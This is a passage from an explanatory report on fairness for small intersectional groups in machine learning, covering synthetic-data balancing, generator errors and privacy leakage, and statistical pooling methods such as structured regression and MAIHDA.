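OR is the odds of being positive in A divided by the odds in B, and ω(x) is B's share of the positives who have features x. If B is the group of 40 and A is everyone else, OR is about 1.72, and giving B the same prevalence as A takes about six more positives. Where all the positives with certain features belong to B, the shift is 0.54, the same as Kamiran and Calders's weights produce in a model that knows who is in the group. But B supplies only 0.27% of all positives, and where ω(x) equals that share, the shift is 0.002. Correcting prevalence for a very small group therefore has almost no effect unless its positives have features that few other positives share.

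In group-size imbalance, group A supplies most of the records, even if both groups have the same share of positives. The model then follows A's pattern wherever the two groups differ. For example, if long employment gaps are associated with default in A but not in B, giving B more of the records raises the predicted odds of repayment for people with long gaps. Under Ma and colleagues' assumptions, the resulting difference in true positive rates grows at least in proportion to how far A's share of the population exceeds one half.

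Full balancing addresses both by adding records until all four cells are as large as the largest. In the dataset of 10,000, it would add 6,960 positives and 6,936 negatives to the group of 40, and 3,976 positives to everyone else. Ma and colleagues prove a lower limit on the benefit, which in outline is

reduction in the gap ≥ K × (prevalence term + group-size term + label term) − C × √ε

The left side is the gap of a model trained on the original data minus the gap of one trained on the balanced data. The prevalence term grows with the difference between the groups' shares of positives, the group-size term grows as A's share rises above one half, and the label term grows with the shortage of positives in A. K is large if many positives fall just short of the cut-off and B has more than its usual share of them. ε measures the generator's error. The error for each cell is the largest difference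 between the probabilities that the real and generated records give to any event, and ε averages these errors, weighting each by the share of the balanced data that the cell's new records make up. The constant C depends on how many people the balanced model places near the cut-off.

The guarantee is hard to satisfy because the penalty depends on the square root of the generator's error, so cutting the error to a quarter only halves the penalty. C is also at least about 11.3 under the definitions Ma and colleagues use, and no gap can shrink by more than 1, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if ε is below 1/128, or 0.8%. New positives for the group of 40 would make up a quarter of the balanced data, so their error would have to stay below about 3% even if the generator were perfect everywhere else.

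Eight people are far too few for that. Suppose half of all such positives own a car. In a random sample of 8, the share who own one will differ from half by 14 percentage points on average, and a generator that learns only from those 8 will reproduce the error. Including errors in combinations of features can only make the total larger. New records might still help the group of 40, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also does not cover SMOTE in general. Ma and colleagues point out that SMOTE's records are confined to a limited number of lines, so they can be very far, by their measure, from a distribution that fills the whole space.

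Even perfect synthetic records can leave a gap between groups, because balancing changes the number of people in each cell but not their characteristics. Suppose a lender uses a single credit score, and 80% of A's positives score above the cut-off but only 65% of B's. An ideal generator will make new positives for B, and 65% of them will also score above it. Adding them may lower the model's cut-off, but if B's positives tend to have lower scores, a smaller share of them will usually pass the new one too. Ma and colleagues show that as the data grow and the generator improves, the gap approaches that of an ideally balanced model, which need not be zero.

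Their finding that training on balanced data comes close to the lowest possible error also depends on counting all four cells equally. In the real population, where the group of 40 makes up 0.4%, a model trained on the original data may still make fewer mistakes.

### Ideal records and weights

Ma and colleagues also point out that, with unlimited data, ideal new records are equivalent to weights, just as copies are. Adding 6,960 ideal positives to the existing 8 has the same effect as giving each of the 8 a weight of 871. If new records do better than weights in practice, the reason must be something other than balance.

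They suggest two possible reasons. New records can cover regions of the data where the group has no members but future applicants may well fall. A generator already trained on other data can also add information that the dataset lacks.

SMOTE improves coverage by assuming that people between two positives are also positive. When it creates a person with an income of $32,000 and a gap of 12 months, nobody has observed such a person repaying a loan. The assumption may be a good one, and it can stop a flexible model from fitting each of the 8 too closely. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that records generated from the same training data provide no independent information about the population.

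A pretrained generator can provide such information because its developers trained it on data from other people. This may not help if that data also included few older Black women, because the generator will then have learned about them mainly from data on everyone else.

### Simulated groups

Ma and colleagues tested full balancing on artificial data with 15 features. They used logistic regression, repeated each experiment 200 times, and measured performance on 5,000 new people from each cell. In one series, groups A and B had 3,000 members each, and the number of positives in B fell in steps from 1,500 to 30. In another, half of each group was positive, and B shrank from 3,000 members to 60 while the total stayed at 6,000.

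Without balancing, the gap generally widened as B shrank. As B's positives became scarcer, the gap widened at first but narrowed at the extreme, because the model was missing more positives in both groups. A developer who watched only the gap might have mistaken this for progress. Full balancing kept the gap much smaller over most of the range, and SMOTE and ADASYN generally did better than weights. Near the extreme, however, the results of balancing became unstable, which Ma and colleagues regard as a limit of such methods when data are very scarce. Even their smallest cell had 30 positives, almost four times the 8 in the group of 40, so the instability would probably be worse for that group.

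Exact balance may also not be the best target. Ma and colleagues propose Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), a procedure for choosing which cells to enlarge and by how much. It starts with no new records and tries changing the number in one cell at a time. To test each option, it divides the training data into three parts, trains on two of them plus the new records, and measures the gap and the accuracy on the real people in the third. It repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. It rejects any option that lowers accuracy, compared with adding no records, by more than the developer allows, which was one percentage point in the simulations. It then picks the remaining option with the smallest gap and repeats the search from there. If no single change narrows the gap by more than 0.3 points, it tries changing several cells at once, and it stops if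 that fails too.

The main comparison used 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in B. The averages were:

| Training | Equal Opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.280 | 0.619 | 0.771 |
| Full balancing, weights | 0.236 | 0.735 | 0.792 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.813 |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 0.206 | 0.758 | 0.816 |
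| ACASA, weights | 0.167 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 | 0.821 |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 0.153 | 0.752 | 0.821 |

Choosing the amounts affected the gap more than choosing between SMOTE and weights. ACASA with weights narrowed the gap further than full balancing with either kind of new record. The gains in accuracy are partly due to the test, in which all four cells were the same size. That gives a model trained on balanced data an advantage it would not have in a population made up mostly of group A.

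SMOTE's advantage over weights may also come partly from the artificial data. Between 4% and 12% of the records in each cell came from a distribution with extreme values, and B's positives had the most. Weighting an extreme record multiplies its influence without moving it, but a SMOTE record made from the same person usually lies nearer the center. Interpolation would therefore have reduced the effect of outliers on the logistic regression, which is useful but has little to do with group size. The difference might be smaller in data with fewer extreme values.

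ACASA would be unreliable for the group of 40, because each third of the training data would contain two or three of the 8 positives. A different prediction for one of them would change the estimated gap by 11 to 17 points, and the procedure acts on improvements of 0.3, so it would mostly choose whichever amounts happened to suit those few people. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for ACASA weakens as the smallest cell in any of the three parts shrinks. They also set SMOTE to use ten nearest neighbors, but only five or six of the group's positives would be left for training.

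They also tested the procedure on real data, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Florida, with men and women as the two groups. Over 100 random divisions of the data, full balancing narrowed the gap and ACASA narrowed it further. When the limit was on accuracy, SMOTE did better than weights and about as well as a diffusion model. The positive outcome was reoffending within two years, so a higher true positive rate for women means the model correctly labels more of them as likely to reoffend. That may be fair, but it doesn't give them an opportunity as a loan would. When the developer then set separate cut-offs for men and women, full balancing sometimes did worse than the original data.

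None of these experiments involved intersectional groups, which Ma and colleagues leave for future work. Full balancing would also be harder with more groups. With 120 groups and two labels, it would mean bringing 240 cells up to the size of the largest, though many would contain only a few real people and some would contain none.

### Building records from parent groups

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, designed a generator specifically for intersectional groups. It makes new records from a group's parent groups, which share all but one of its attributes. For Black women over 65, the parents are Black women, Black people over 65, and women over 65. For the positive label, the generator draws one positive from each parent group and combines the three:

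x_new = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three people's features and the w's are weights the generator learns. For negatives, it gives the three people equal weight and learns how much to scale each feature. It adjusts the weights until the new records are distributed similarly to the group's real members and to the members of its parent groups. All groups share the same weights, which keeps the generator from overfitting to small groups.

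Maheshwari and colleagues tested this method on four datasets: two of written answers, one of tweets, and one of photographs of celebrities. A pretrained network first converted each text or image into a list of numbers. In the worst-off group, the false positive rate, which is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly labels positive, fell from 0.51 to 0.35 for predicting anxiety, from 0.46 to 0.36 for detecting hate speech, and from 0.34 to 0.21 for recognizing smiles in the photographs. The rate also fell in the best-off groups, and the researchers conclude that the method does not achieve fairness by making some groups worse off.

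That conclusion holds only for false positives. On the photographs, balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The overall false positive rate probably did not rise, so the true positive rate probably fell by about 10 percentage points or more. The new records may have made the model predict fewer positives overall. That is an improvement if a positive prediction is an accusation of hate speech, but if it meant approving a loan, many more people who would have repaid would be refused.

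It is also unclear how much the parent groups contribute. Maheshwari and colleagues tested this by building records for each group from the parents of its opposite, so that white men under 45 would be used to make records for Black women over 65. They scored the results with a measure that combines the difference between groups with the performance of the worse-off one, where lower is better. For anxiety, the score was 0.52 without new records, 0.39 with the proper parents and 0.40 with the unrelated ones. For hate speech, the three scores were 0.46, 0.27 and 0.29. The generator still learned to match the group's real members in these tests, which may be why the choice of parents made so little difference. On the photographs, however, the proper parents' advantage grew as the number of attributes increased and the groups became smaller.

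When the researchers used a more complex generator, whose records a classifier could hardly tell from real ones, the balance between fairness and accuracy got worse. They suspect that more realistic records also reproduce the biases in the data. The groups they tested were also far larger than the group of 40. The tweets, for example, included 3,277 examples for African American men under 45, so the method has yet to be shown to work with a few dozen.

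### Why rows of numbers draw few objections

Wang and colleagues argue that ethical concerns can be enough to rule out a technique for imbalanced data, however well it works. Their example is generated faces. An interpolated record with an income of $32,000 and an employment gap of 12 months does not look like anyone. It shows no skin color or expression for a viewer to judge, and it does not resemble past caricatures of a group. The group appears only as a code in one or two columns, and the developer can delete the record after training.

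Privacy is a more serious concern, especially in a tiny group. If λ is close to 0, a SMOTE record nearly copies a real person's. Someone with all 6,960 new positives could also trace the lines back to the 8 people at their ends, at least if the developer had not rounded the numbers. This would be a strong reason not to publish the records, but a much weaker reason not to train on them in private.

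Mixing features can avoid the objections to generated pictures even when the original data are pictures. Maheshwari and colleagues used a network to turn photographs of real people's faces into lists of numbers, then combined those numbers. Their method never turns the combined numbers back into a face.

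## Missing groups and impossible combinations in synthetic records

Synthetic records can describe a group wrongly, and the mistake is hard to notice. Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, looked for such mistakes in synthetic versions of US adult census data from the 1990s. The original data included people from 40 countries, but one of the first synthetic versions covered only 31 of them. Very few people in the original data came from the nine missing countries. Some rare occupations and levels of education also disappeared, and one of the generators that lost rare cases was designed for fairness.

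Another version, generated by CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, reproduced the age distribution closely, and combinations of age, income and gender fairly well. It did much worse on combinations of gender, occupation and marital status. The original had one husband recorded as female, and the synthetic version had 259. The synthetic version also had 333 people recorded as both single and a husband or wife. More than 100 of them were never-married husbands earning under $50,000, a combination that did not occur in the original. The original included widowed women working in tech support, but the synthetic version had none.

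Lee and colleagues call these errors intersectional hallucinations. They use the term mainly for combinations of attributes that are common in the synthetic data but rare or impossible in the real data, and also for real combinations that are missing from the synthetic data. They note that a woman can be a husband in some countries today, but a copy of these records should not contain 259 female husbands.

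### How generators lose and invent combinations

In a generative adversarial network, the generator is trained only to make records that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. It can do this fairly well by producing common kinds of people, and leaving out a country with five emigrants barely affects its score. Leaving out kinds of records in this way is called mode collapse, and face generators can neglect rare groups similarly.

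Lee and colleagues also blame distributions with their tails cut off. The Synthetic Data Vault, a widely used software package, originally modeled each column with one of four standard curves. By default it chose between a flat distribution and a bell curve with its ends cut off, which excludes people with extreme values. This could matter for columns such as income, but it explains the missing countries less well because countries have no high or low values. Mode collapse seems the likelier cause of those gaps.

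Rare combinations can also disappear by chance. If a combination occurs once in a dataset of 10,000 records, even a perfect generator will leave it out of 37% of synthetic datasets of the same size. Chance could therefore explain the loss of a country represented by one or two people, but a country represented by ten would disappear by chance in only about one in 22,000 datasets.

Impossible combinations arise when a generator matches each column but not the connections between columns. Suppose a third of the people in a dataset are women and 40% are husbands. A generator that drew each column separately would get both shares right, but about 13% of its records would be female husbands. CTGAN learns these connections only approximately. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) found a similar problem with a newer generator, TabSyn. "Unknown" occupations were about as common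 in TabSyn's synthetic census records as in the real ones, but a model trained to detect synthetic records used that value as evidence that a record was synthetic, probably because it appeared in unrealistic combinations.

Small errors about a large group can distort the data on a small one. In the dataset of 10,000, a generator might mistakenly give the race, gender and age of the group of 40 to 0.2% of the records it makes for everyone else. That would add about 20 records to the group, so a third of its synthetic members would have the majority's patterns of income and employment.

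### Whether careful curation can remove the errors

Lee and colleagues argue that intersectional hallucinations are what makes data synthetic, so developers cannot remove them all without defeating the purpose of making it. Their experiments seem to weaken a strong version of this claim, because they recovered the nine countries by adjusting their methods. Johnson writes in PsyPost's *Intersectional hallucinations* that this was possible, "but only with careful curation".

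The claim is right in the narrower sense that synthetic data has to differ from the original somewhere. But the differences need not include impossible combinations, such as a hundred husbands recorded as never married. A second random sample from the same population would also differ from the first, without containing such records.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes methods for correcting records after generation. For example, a simple rule could delete any record that lists someone as both single and a husband. But such rules can also remove real minorities. A rule that all husbands are male would delete the one female husband in the original data. That record may be a clerical error or may describe someone the census categories did not fit.

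Curators also have to know which combinations to check. The census data's 15 columns make 455 sets of three and 3,003 sets of five, each with many possible combinations of values. Restoring a missing country does not ensure that its emigrants have the right ages and jobs. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers must decide which combinations matter for a particular use, which seems right even if the stronger claim is not.

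Some unfamiliar combinations do no harm. In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues ran seven generators on 6,354 versions of 12 large health datasets. They counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if it matched nobody in the population. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, yet models trained on the synthetic records predicted outcomes about as well whether the rate was high or low. The largest estimated effect was a drop of 0.0002 in AUC.

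Their definition includes plausible people who don't exist. With dozens of columns, most real people have a unique combination of values, so even an excellent generator would produce many of these records. The reassuring result is also about performance across everyone, which a group of 40 barely affects.

### Why quality differs between groups

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines three reasons why synthetic data may represent some groups less accurately than others. The generator may be too simple to capture a group's patterns, the group may have too few members to estimate those patterns, or noise added for privacy may obscure them.

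They tested generators on census survey records of nearly 490,000 Americans, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each group they compared every pair of columns in the real and synthetic data and calculated the share of records that would have to change for the two to match. These are the average shares, in percent, for MST, a generator that allows only a simple tree of connections between columns:

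| Version of MST | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, no privacy noise | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| One model for everyone, strong privacy noise | 7.9 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Separate model for each group, no privacy noise | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Separate model for each group, strong privacy noise | 5.6 | 7.5 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

With one model for everyone, the error for Black women is more than twice that for white women, and removing the privacy noise hardly helps. Separate models reduce the error for Black women from 16.4 to 6.3, so most of it came from using one simple structure for all four groups. Strong privacy noise removes nearly all of that improvement for Black women, but white men still benefit from separate models.

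The noise comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that adding one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of about e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise, and strong noise here means an ε of 1. The noise is as large for small groups as for large ones. Suppose a generator counts people in 20 different tables and divides an ε of 1 equally among them. Each count will then be off by 20 on average, which matters little for a count of 7,000 but is more than double a count of 8.

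Sampling error is easier to see in their artificial data. When one group made up 10% of the records, every generator tended to reproduce it less accurately than the other group, even though the smaller group still had about 4,000 people. Sampling error is about ten times as large with 40 people, so separate models would be much riskier for the group of 40.

More accurate synthetic records do not always train better models either. Without privacy noise, separate MST models produced much more accurate records of Black women than the single model did. But compared with a classifier trained on real data, one trained on the separate models' records lost 11.4 points of AUC for Black women, while one trained on the single model's records lost 9.9.

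Synthetic medical records can underrepresent some groups and overrepresent others. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three generators on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and grouped the patients by age, race, gender and survival. In the output of one generator, CTGAN, 21 groups had less than 80% of their real share of patients and 32 had more than 125%. Black men who died were among the overrepresented groups, so a model trained on these records could overestimate Black men's risk of death.

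Salarian and colleagues then took every combination of age, race and gender with fewer than 150 real patients, added generated records to bring it up to 150, and retrained the generators. The number of groups with less than 80% of their real share fell from 21 to 16 for CTGAN, from 25 to 12 for MedGAN and from 24 to 13 for HealthGAN. More groups therefore had about the right number of patients, but those patients did not necessarily have realistic diagnoses. In a group with only 40 real patients, 110 of the 150 records would be synthetic, and MedGAN and HealthGAN would have to learn to generate them from those 40 alone.

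### Copying eight people or inventing them

If a generator fits the group's 8 positives closely, it will nearly copy them and may expose real people, but with a looser fit it will largely invent the new records.

*SoK* (2026) measured the danger of copying in synthetic census records made from 10,000 real ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status tried to guess the person's other attributes, with more credit for guessing rare values. Against TabDDPM, a diffusion model, the attacker's average score was 8.4% for American Indian and Alaska Native people, a group of only about 110, and 1.2% for white people. Few synthetic records shared the smaller group's combinations of attributes, so the ones that did tended to point to particular people.

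A separate test on 1,000 records showed that TabDDPM had memorized some of them. Attackers correctly guessed the income of 86.4% of people in its training data and 72.9% of people not in it. For Synthpop, a generator of similar quality, the figures were 73.7% and 72.1%. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) also cites evidence that attacks succeed more often against minorities and people with unusual records.

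Differential privacy spread the risk much more evenly. With an ε of 1, MST kept the attacker's average score below 0.3% for every racial group. But the same generator, with the same ε, had twice the error for Black women in Andrey and colleagues' experiments. In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) found a related trade-off in education data, where the generator that best balanced privacy and fairness lost predictive accuracy.

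It is also very hard to check whether such a small group is safe. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) covers an attack that wrongly flags 1% of people who were not in the training data, and a test that tolerates a leak of 5%. A group needs 49 members for a leak of that size to produce at least one hit 95% of the time. With 8 members, the attack would find nobody about 61% of the time.

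Testing the whole dataset at once is no better, because exposing all 40 members of the group would raise the overall leak by only 0.4 percentage points. Tapre, who develops a commercial synthetic-data product, showed this on banking records in which 3% of people had the rare outcome. One test combined real records for the majority with SMOTE records for the rare outcome. An attack identified 15 to 19% of the people with the rare outcome whose records SMOTE had used, but the release still passed the overall test. TVAE, a learned generator, leaked almost nothing, but it made at most two records with the rare outcome in each release of 4,521, when a proportionate number would have been about 136.

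To avoid copying real people, a developer might ask a language model to invent members of the group from its training data. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models' simulated survey answers with those of real Americans. In the real data, the opinions of people with two identities, such as Black Republicans, were close to the sum of each identity's effects. The models mostly reproduced one identity and ignored the other. In 75 to 82% of comparisons, a model's errors for one identity alone explained its errors for the pair better than the sum of its errors for both. The models most consistently dropped race and religion, the identities that most influenced real opinions. A model asked for records of Black women over 65 might therefore produce records closer to those of women over 65 in general, although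 the study covered opinions, not loan or medical records.

### Repeated training on generated data

Lee and colleagues worry that people will add synthetic records to shared datasets without labeling them. Later generators would then train partly on the output of earlier ones. Suppose each generator's only error is random sampling, and each trains only on the 10,000 records produced by the one before. A cell of 8 people then has about a 25% chance of vanishing within ten rounds and a 48% chance within twenty, and once it vanishes it cannot return. A cell of 3,000 has almost no chance of vanishing.

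Real generators also make systematic errors, which can speed this up. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites research in which repeated training gradually removed the tails of distributions and harmed the representation of minorities most, and other studies in which keeping earlier real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. If the 8 real positives stay in the training data every time, their cell cannot disappear. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that stability depends on the share of real data and the quality of the first generator. This puts a group of 40 at a disadvantage, because the first generator is likely to be poor for them even if it is good overall.

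Ordinary quality checks can miss harm from synthetic data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were repeatedly trained on synthetic text based on a dataset of biographies, demographic disparities grew even while the models got better at predicting text.

Filters meant to remove bad records can also remove valid ones. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital or bank that keeps only the synthetic records that resemble its own data. If its data lacks some kinds of people, the filter removes them from the synthetic data too, and repeated filtering speeds up model collapse. They reduced this loss by building a shared reference from several institutions' data without exchanging the raw records. Salarian and colleagues' method includes a similar filter, which discards generated patients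 who fall outside the range of most real ones. Even one round of such filtering could reject an accurate record of an unusual member of a small group.

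## Learning about a small group from groups that share an identity

A developer with too few records of Black women can also use records of groups that share an identity with them. Wang and colleagues propose learning about Black women partly from Black men and white women. Datasets usually contain far more records of these two groups, and every record describes a real person. The approach works only if the same features predict the outcome in similar ways across the groups, which a shared identity does not guarantee. Gay women and gay men, for example, may differ in ways that matter for a prediction.

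### Can Black men and white women stand in for Black women?

Wang and colleagues tested this on Californian census data, with models that predicted income, public health coverage or travel time to work. They trained a small neural network on one group at a time, with the same number of people from each, and tested every version on Black women. They measured the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUC ignores differences in how common the outcome is, which a developer can correct fairly easily afterward. The results in percent, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

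| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public health coverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Travel time | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

The choice of training group hardly affected the model's income predictions for Black women, so a shortage of Black women in the training data need not harm them on that task. It mattered a lot for travel time, where training on Black women worked best, training on a group that shared one identity with them came next, and training on white men was clearly worst. The evidence for public health coverage is weaker, because training on Black women beat training on Black men by only one point, which is within the margin of error.

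A second experiment tested whether data from a mixture of white women and Black men could replace data from Black women. For public health coverage and travel time, the researchers found the mixture that gave the highest AUC on a separate set of Black women. They then replaced more and more of the mixture with data from Black women, keeping the total number of people the same. For public health coverage, this raised the AUC very little, so the model had already learned most of what it needed from the mixture. For travel time, the AUC rose more, which suggests that some patterns among Black women do not appear in either related group.

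Wang and colleagues call these results "somewhat noisy". They come from five random splits of the data and one type of model, and another type might learn more or less from the same people. The researchers also needed labeled records of Black women to choose the mixture, which a developer with a small group lacks. With 8 positives and 32 negatives, an AUC of 67% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the group of 40 is too small to show whether training on white women lowers the AUC by four points.

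In another respect, the design probably understates the value of borrowing, because it gives every source the same number of people. A real developer might have data on 40 Black women and 4,000 Black men. Even for travel time, a model trained on the men could easily do better on Black women than one trained on the 40 women.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling makes one estimate from the group's own data and another from related groups, then takes a weighted average. Suppose a lender wants to know what share of the group of 40 would repay a loan. Eight of them did, which is 20%. The rates among people who share the group's other identities (women, Black people and people over 65, say) predict 28%. If the lender gives this prediction the weight of 60 people, the estimate is

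(40 × 20% + 60 × 28%) / (40 + 60) = 24.8%

The group's own data has 40% of the weight here. In general its share is *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of people in the group and *k* is the weight of the prediction. If the observed rate stayed at 20% as the lender collected more records, the estimate would move toward it:

| People in the group | Weight on the group's own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
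| 10 | 14% | 26.9% |
| 40 | 40% | 24.8% |
| 240 | 80% | 21.6% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 20.5% |

The right *k* depends on how well such predictions usually work:

*k* = variance between individuals within a group / variance of groups' true rates around their predicted rates

For a rate of 28%, the numerator is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.2. A *k* of 60 implies that groups' true rates typically differ from their predictions by about 6 percentage points. If the typical difference were 3 points, *k* would be 224 and the estimate would be 26.8%. If it were 12 points, *k* would be 14 and the estimate would be 22.1%. A model can estimate the typical difference from the data when there are 120 groups, but four groups provide very little information about it.

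Pooling reduces noise but adds some bias. If the group's true rate is 24%, its own observed rate will typically be off by 6.8 points, and the pooled estimate by only 3.6. But if the group is distinctive, with a true rate of 10%, the related groups' higher rates will raise the pooled estimate to an average of 20.8%. Its typical error will then be 11 points, against 4.7 for the group's own observed rate. With these weights, pooling is the better choice only if the true rate is between about 19% and 40%, which the lender cannot know in advance.

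The same method can apply to the weights inside a model, such as the weight it gives to employment gaps. The group has its own weight, but the model pulls it toward the weight for everyone else unless the group's data strongly support a different value.

### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used pooling to measure how well a finished model works for each group. They first calculate a score, such as accuracy, from each group's own data. They then fit a regression to these scores:

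expected score = average + race term + age term + gender term + the group's own term

The regression can also include other factors, such as how many days a group's members had spent in the hospital. A penalty on the size of the terms (the lasso) sets many of them to zero. Errors on small groups count for less in the fit because their scores are noisier, so a small group keeps its own term only if its score is far from what the other terms predict. Otherwise its estimate comes from the terms for race, age and gender. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own score, and with a very large penalty it gives every group the same score.

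They tested it on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. They treated about 74,000 admissions as the whole population, so they knew each group's true score. They then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. A sample had 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 members. It included 620 women over 80, only 6 of them Hispanic. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals shrank by at most 20%, so much uncertainty remained.

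Two older methods did about as well, although they ignore shared identities and pull every group's estimate toward one overall average. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from reducing noise rather than from learning about Hispanic women over 80 from other Hispanic people or other women.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, got a different result when they estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Estimates from each task's own questions had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pulling them toward a common average barely helped. The error fell to 6.1 points when they used earlier models' accuracy on the questions, and to 5.9 when they also pooled related tasks. The results probably differ because accuracy varies a lot between tasks, while several of the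 scores in the diabetes study hardly varied between groups. When groups differ widely, a common average predicts each of them poorly, so pooling needs a better prediction for each group.

### MAIHDA

Social scientists and epidemiologists use a similar method called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. "Discriminatory" here refers to how well group membership distinguishes people with different outcomes, not to unfair treatment. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, treat each combination of identities as a context that people live in, much as education researchers treat schools:

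outcome = additive effects of the person's identities + group effect + individual difference

The group effect is what the additive effects don't explain. The model assumes that group effects follow a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width from all the groups together. This takes far fewer parameters than a conventional regression with every interaction. The tutorial divides 33,000 simulated people into 384 groups by sex, race, education, income and age. The regression would need 383 terms to distinguish them, while MAIHDA needs 12 additive effects and one width. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, add that researchers can keep every group in the analysis, however small.

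The tutorial's outcome is a measure of blood sugar. The groups' observed averages range from 23.5 to 53.8 (standard deviation 3.9), while MAIHDA's estimates range from 34.2 to 48.1 (standard deviation 2.7). Much of this narrowing removes noise, since some groups have fewer than 10 members. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* presents this pull toward the mean as protection against false positives in small groups, but the pull would also shrink real differences, making disparities in those groups harder to see. *A Multilevel Analysis of HIV Care Outcomes Across Age, Race, and Housing*, which applies MAIHDA to American women veterans, advises caution about groups of fewer than 10.

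With MAIHDA, researchers also don't have to choose between broad and narrow racial labels. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) used it to estimate introductory physics results for 19 Asian subgroups that researchers often combine into one group. Each subgroup has its own estimate, but the estimates for small subgroups also draw on data from the others.

### When the groups differ more than the model allows

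Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, tested pooling on groups about as small as those discussed here. The main American school assessment does not publish average scores for groups with fewer than 62 students in the sample, so in some years more than 40 states have had no result for American Indian and Alaska Native students. Yavuz and Kaplan simulated eighth-grade mathematics scores, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and estimated averages for small racial groups within states. They did this once for the ten states most like the rest of the country and once for the ten least like it.

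The standard model adds a state effect to a racial effect that is the same in every state. Unlike MAIHDA, it has no separate term for Asian students in Alaska, for example. The alternative lets racial gaps vary between states and learns from the data how strongly to pull each gap toward the national one. These are the average errors in points:

| Students sampled from the group | Similar states, standard model | Similar states, flexible model | Different states, standard model | Different states, flexible model |
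|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 6.8 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Over 3, up to 10 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Over 10, up to 30 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Over 30 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The standard model was more accurate for nearly empty groups, but Yavuz and Kaplan point out that this was largely because the simulation was set up with those groups' true averages near the national average. The flexible model did better for groups of more than 10 in the ten unusual states.

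The standard model was also badly overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in the similar states and 50% in the different ones, while the flexible model's did so 93% of the time in both. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, the standard model's intervals contained the true average only 2% of the time, and its average error was 18.6 points. The flexible model reduced that error to 6.8 points. However, a plain average of 26 students' scores would be off by roughly 6 points, so the flexible model did well mainly because it borrowed almost no information. Yavuz and Kaplan report no gain in precision over using each group's own data in this simulation.

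### Does borrowing assume away intersectionality?

*Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality* recounts that Black feminist scholars developed intersectionality partly as a criticism of adding up separate disadvantages. Gohar and Cheng note that biases can affect an intersectional group without affecting the larger groups it belongs to. A method that predicts Black women's outcomes from those of Black people and women therefore seems to rely on an assumption that intersectionality rejects. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, warning that relying on it too much can defeat the purpose of intersectionality and that a mathematical pattern does not imply a similar structure in society. For example, gender may always depend on race in practice, even if a model can treat them separately.

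Pooling can understate the disadvantage that comes from the combination of race and gender. In the earlier example, a lender approves 25% of Black women, but adding the separate disadvantages of race and gender predicts 45%. If the data include 40 Black women and the prediction is given the weight of 60 people, the pooled estimate is 37%, which leaves out 12 of the 20 points that come from the combination.

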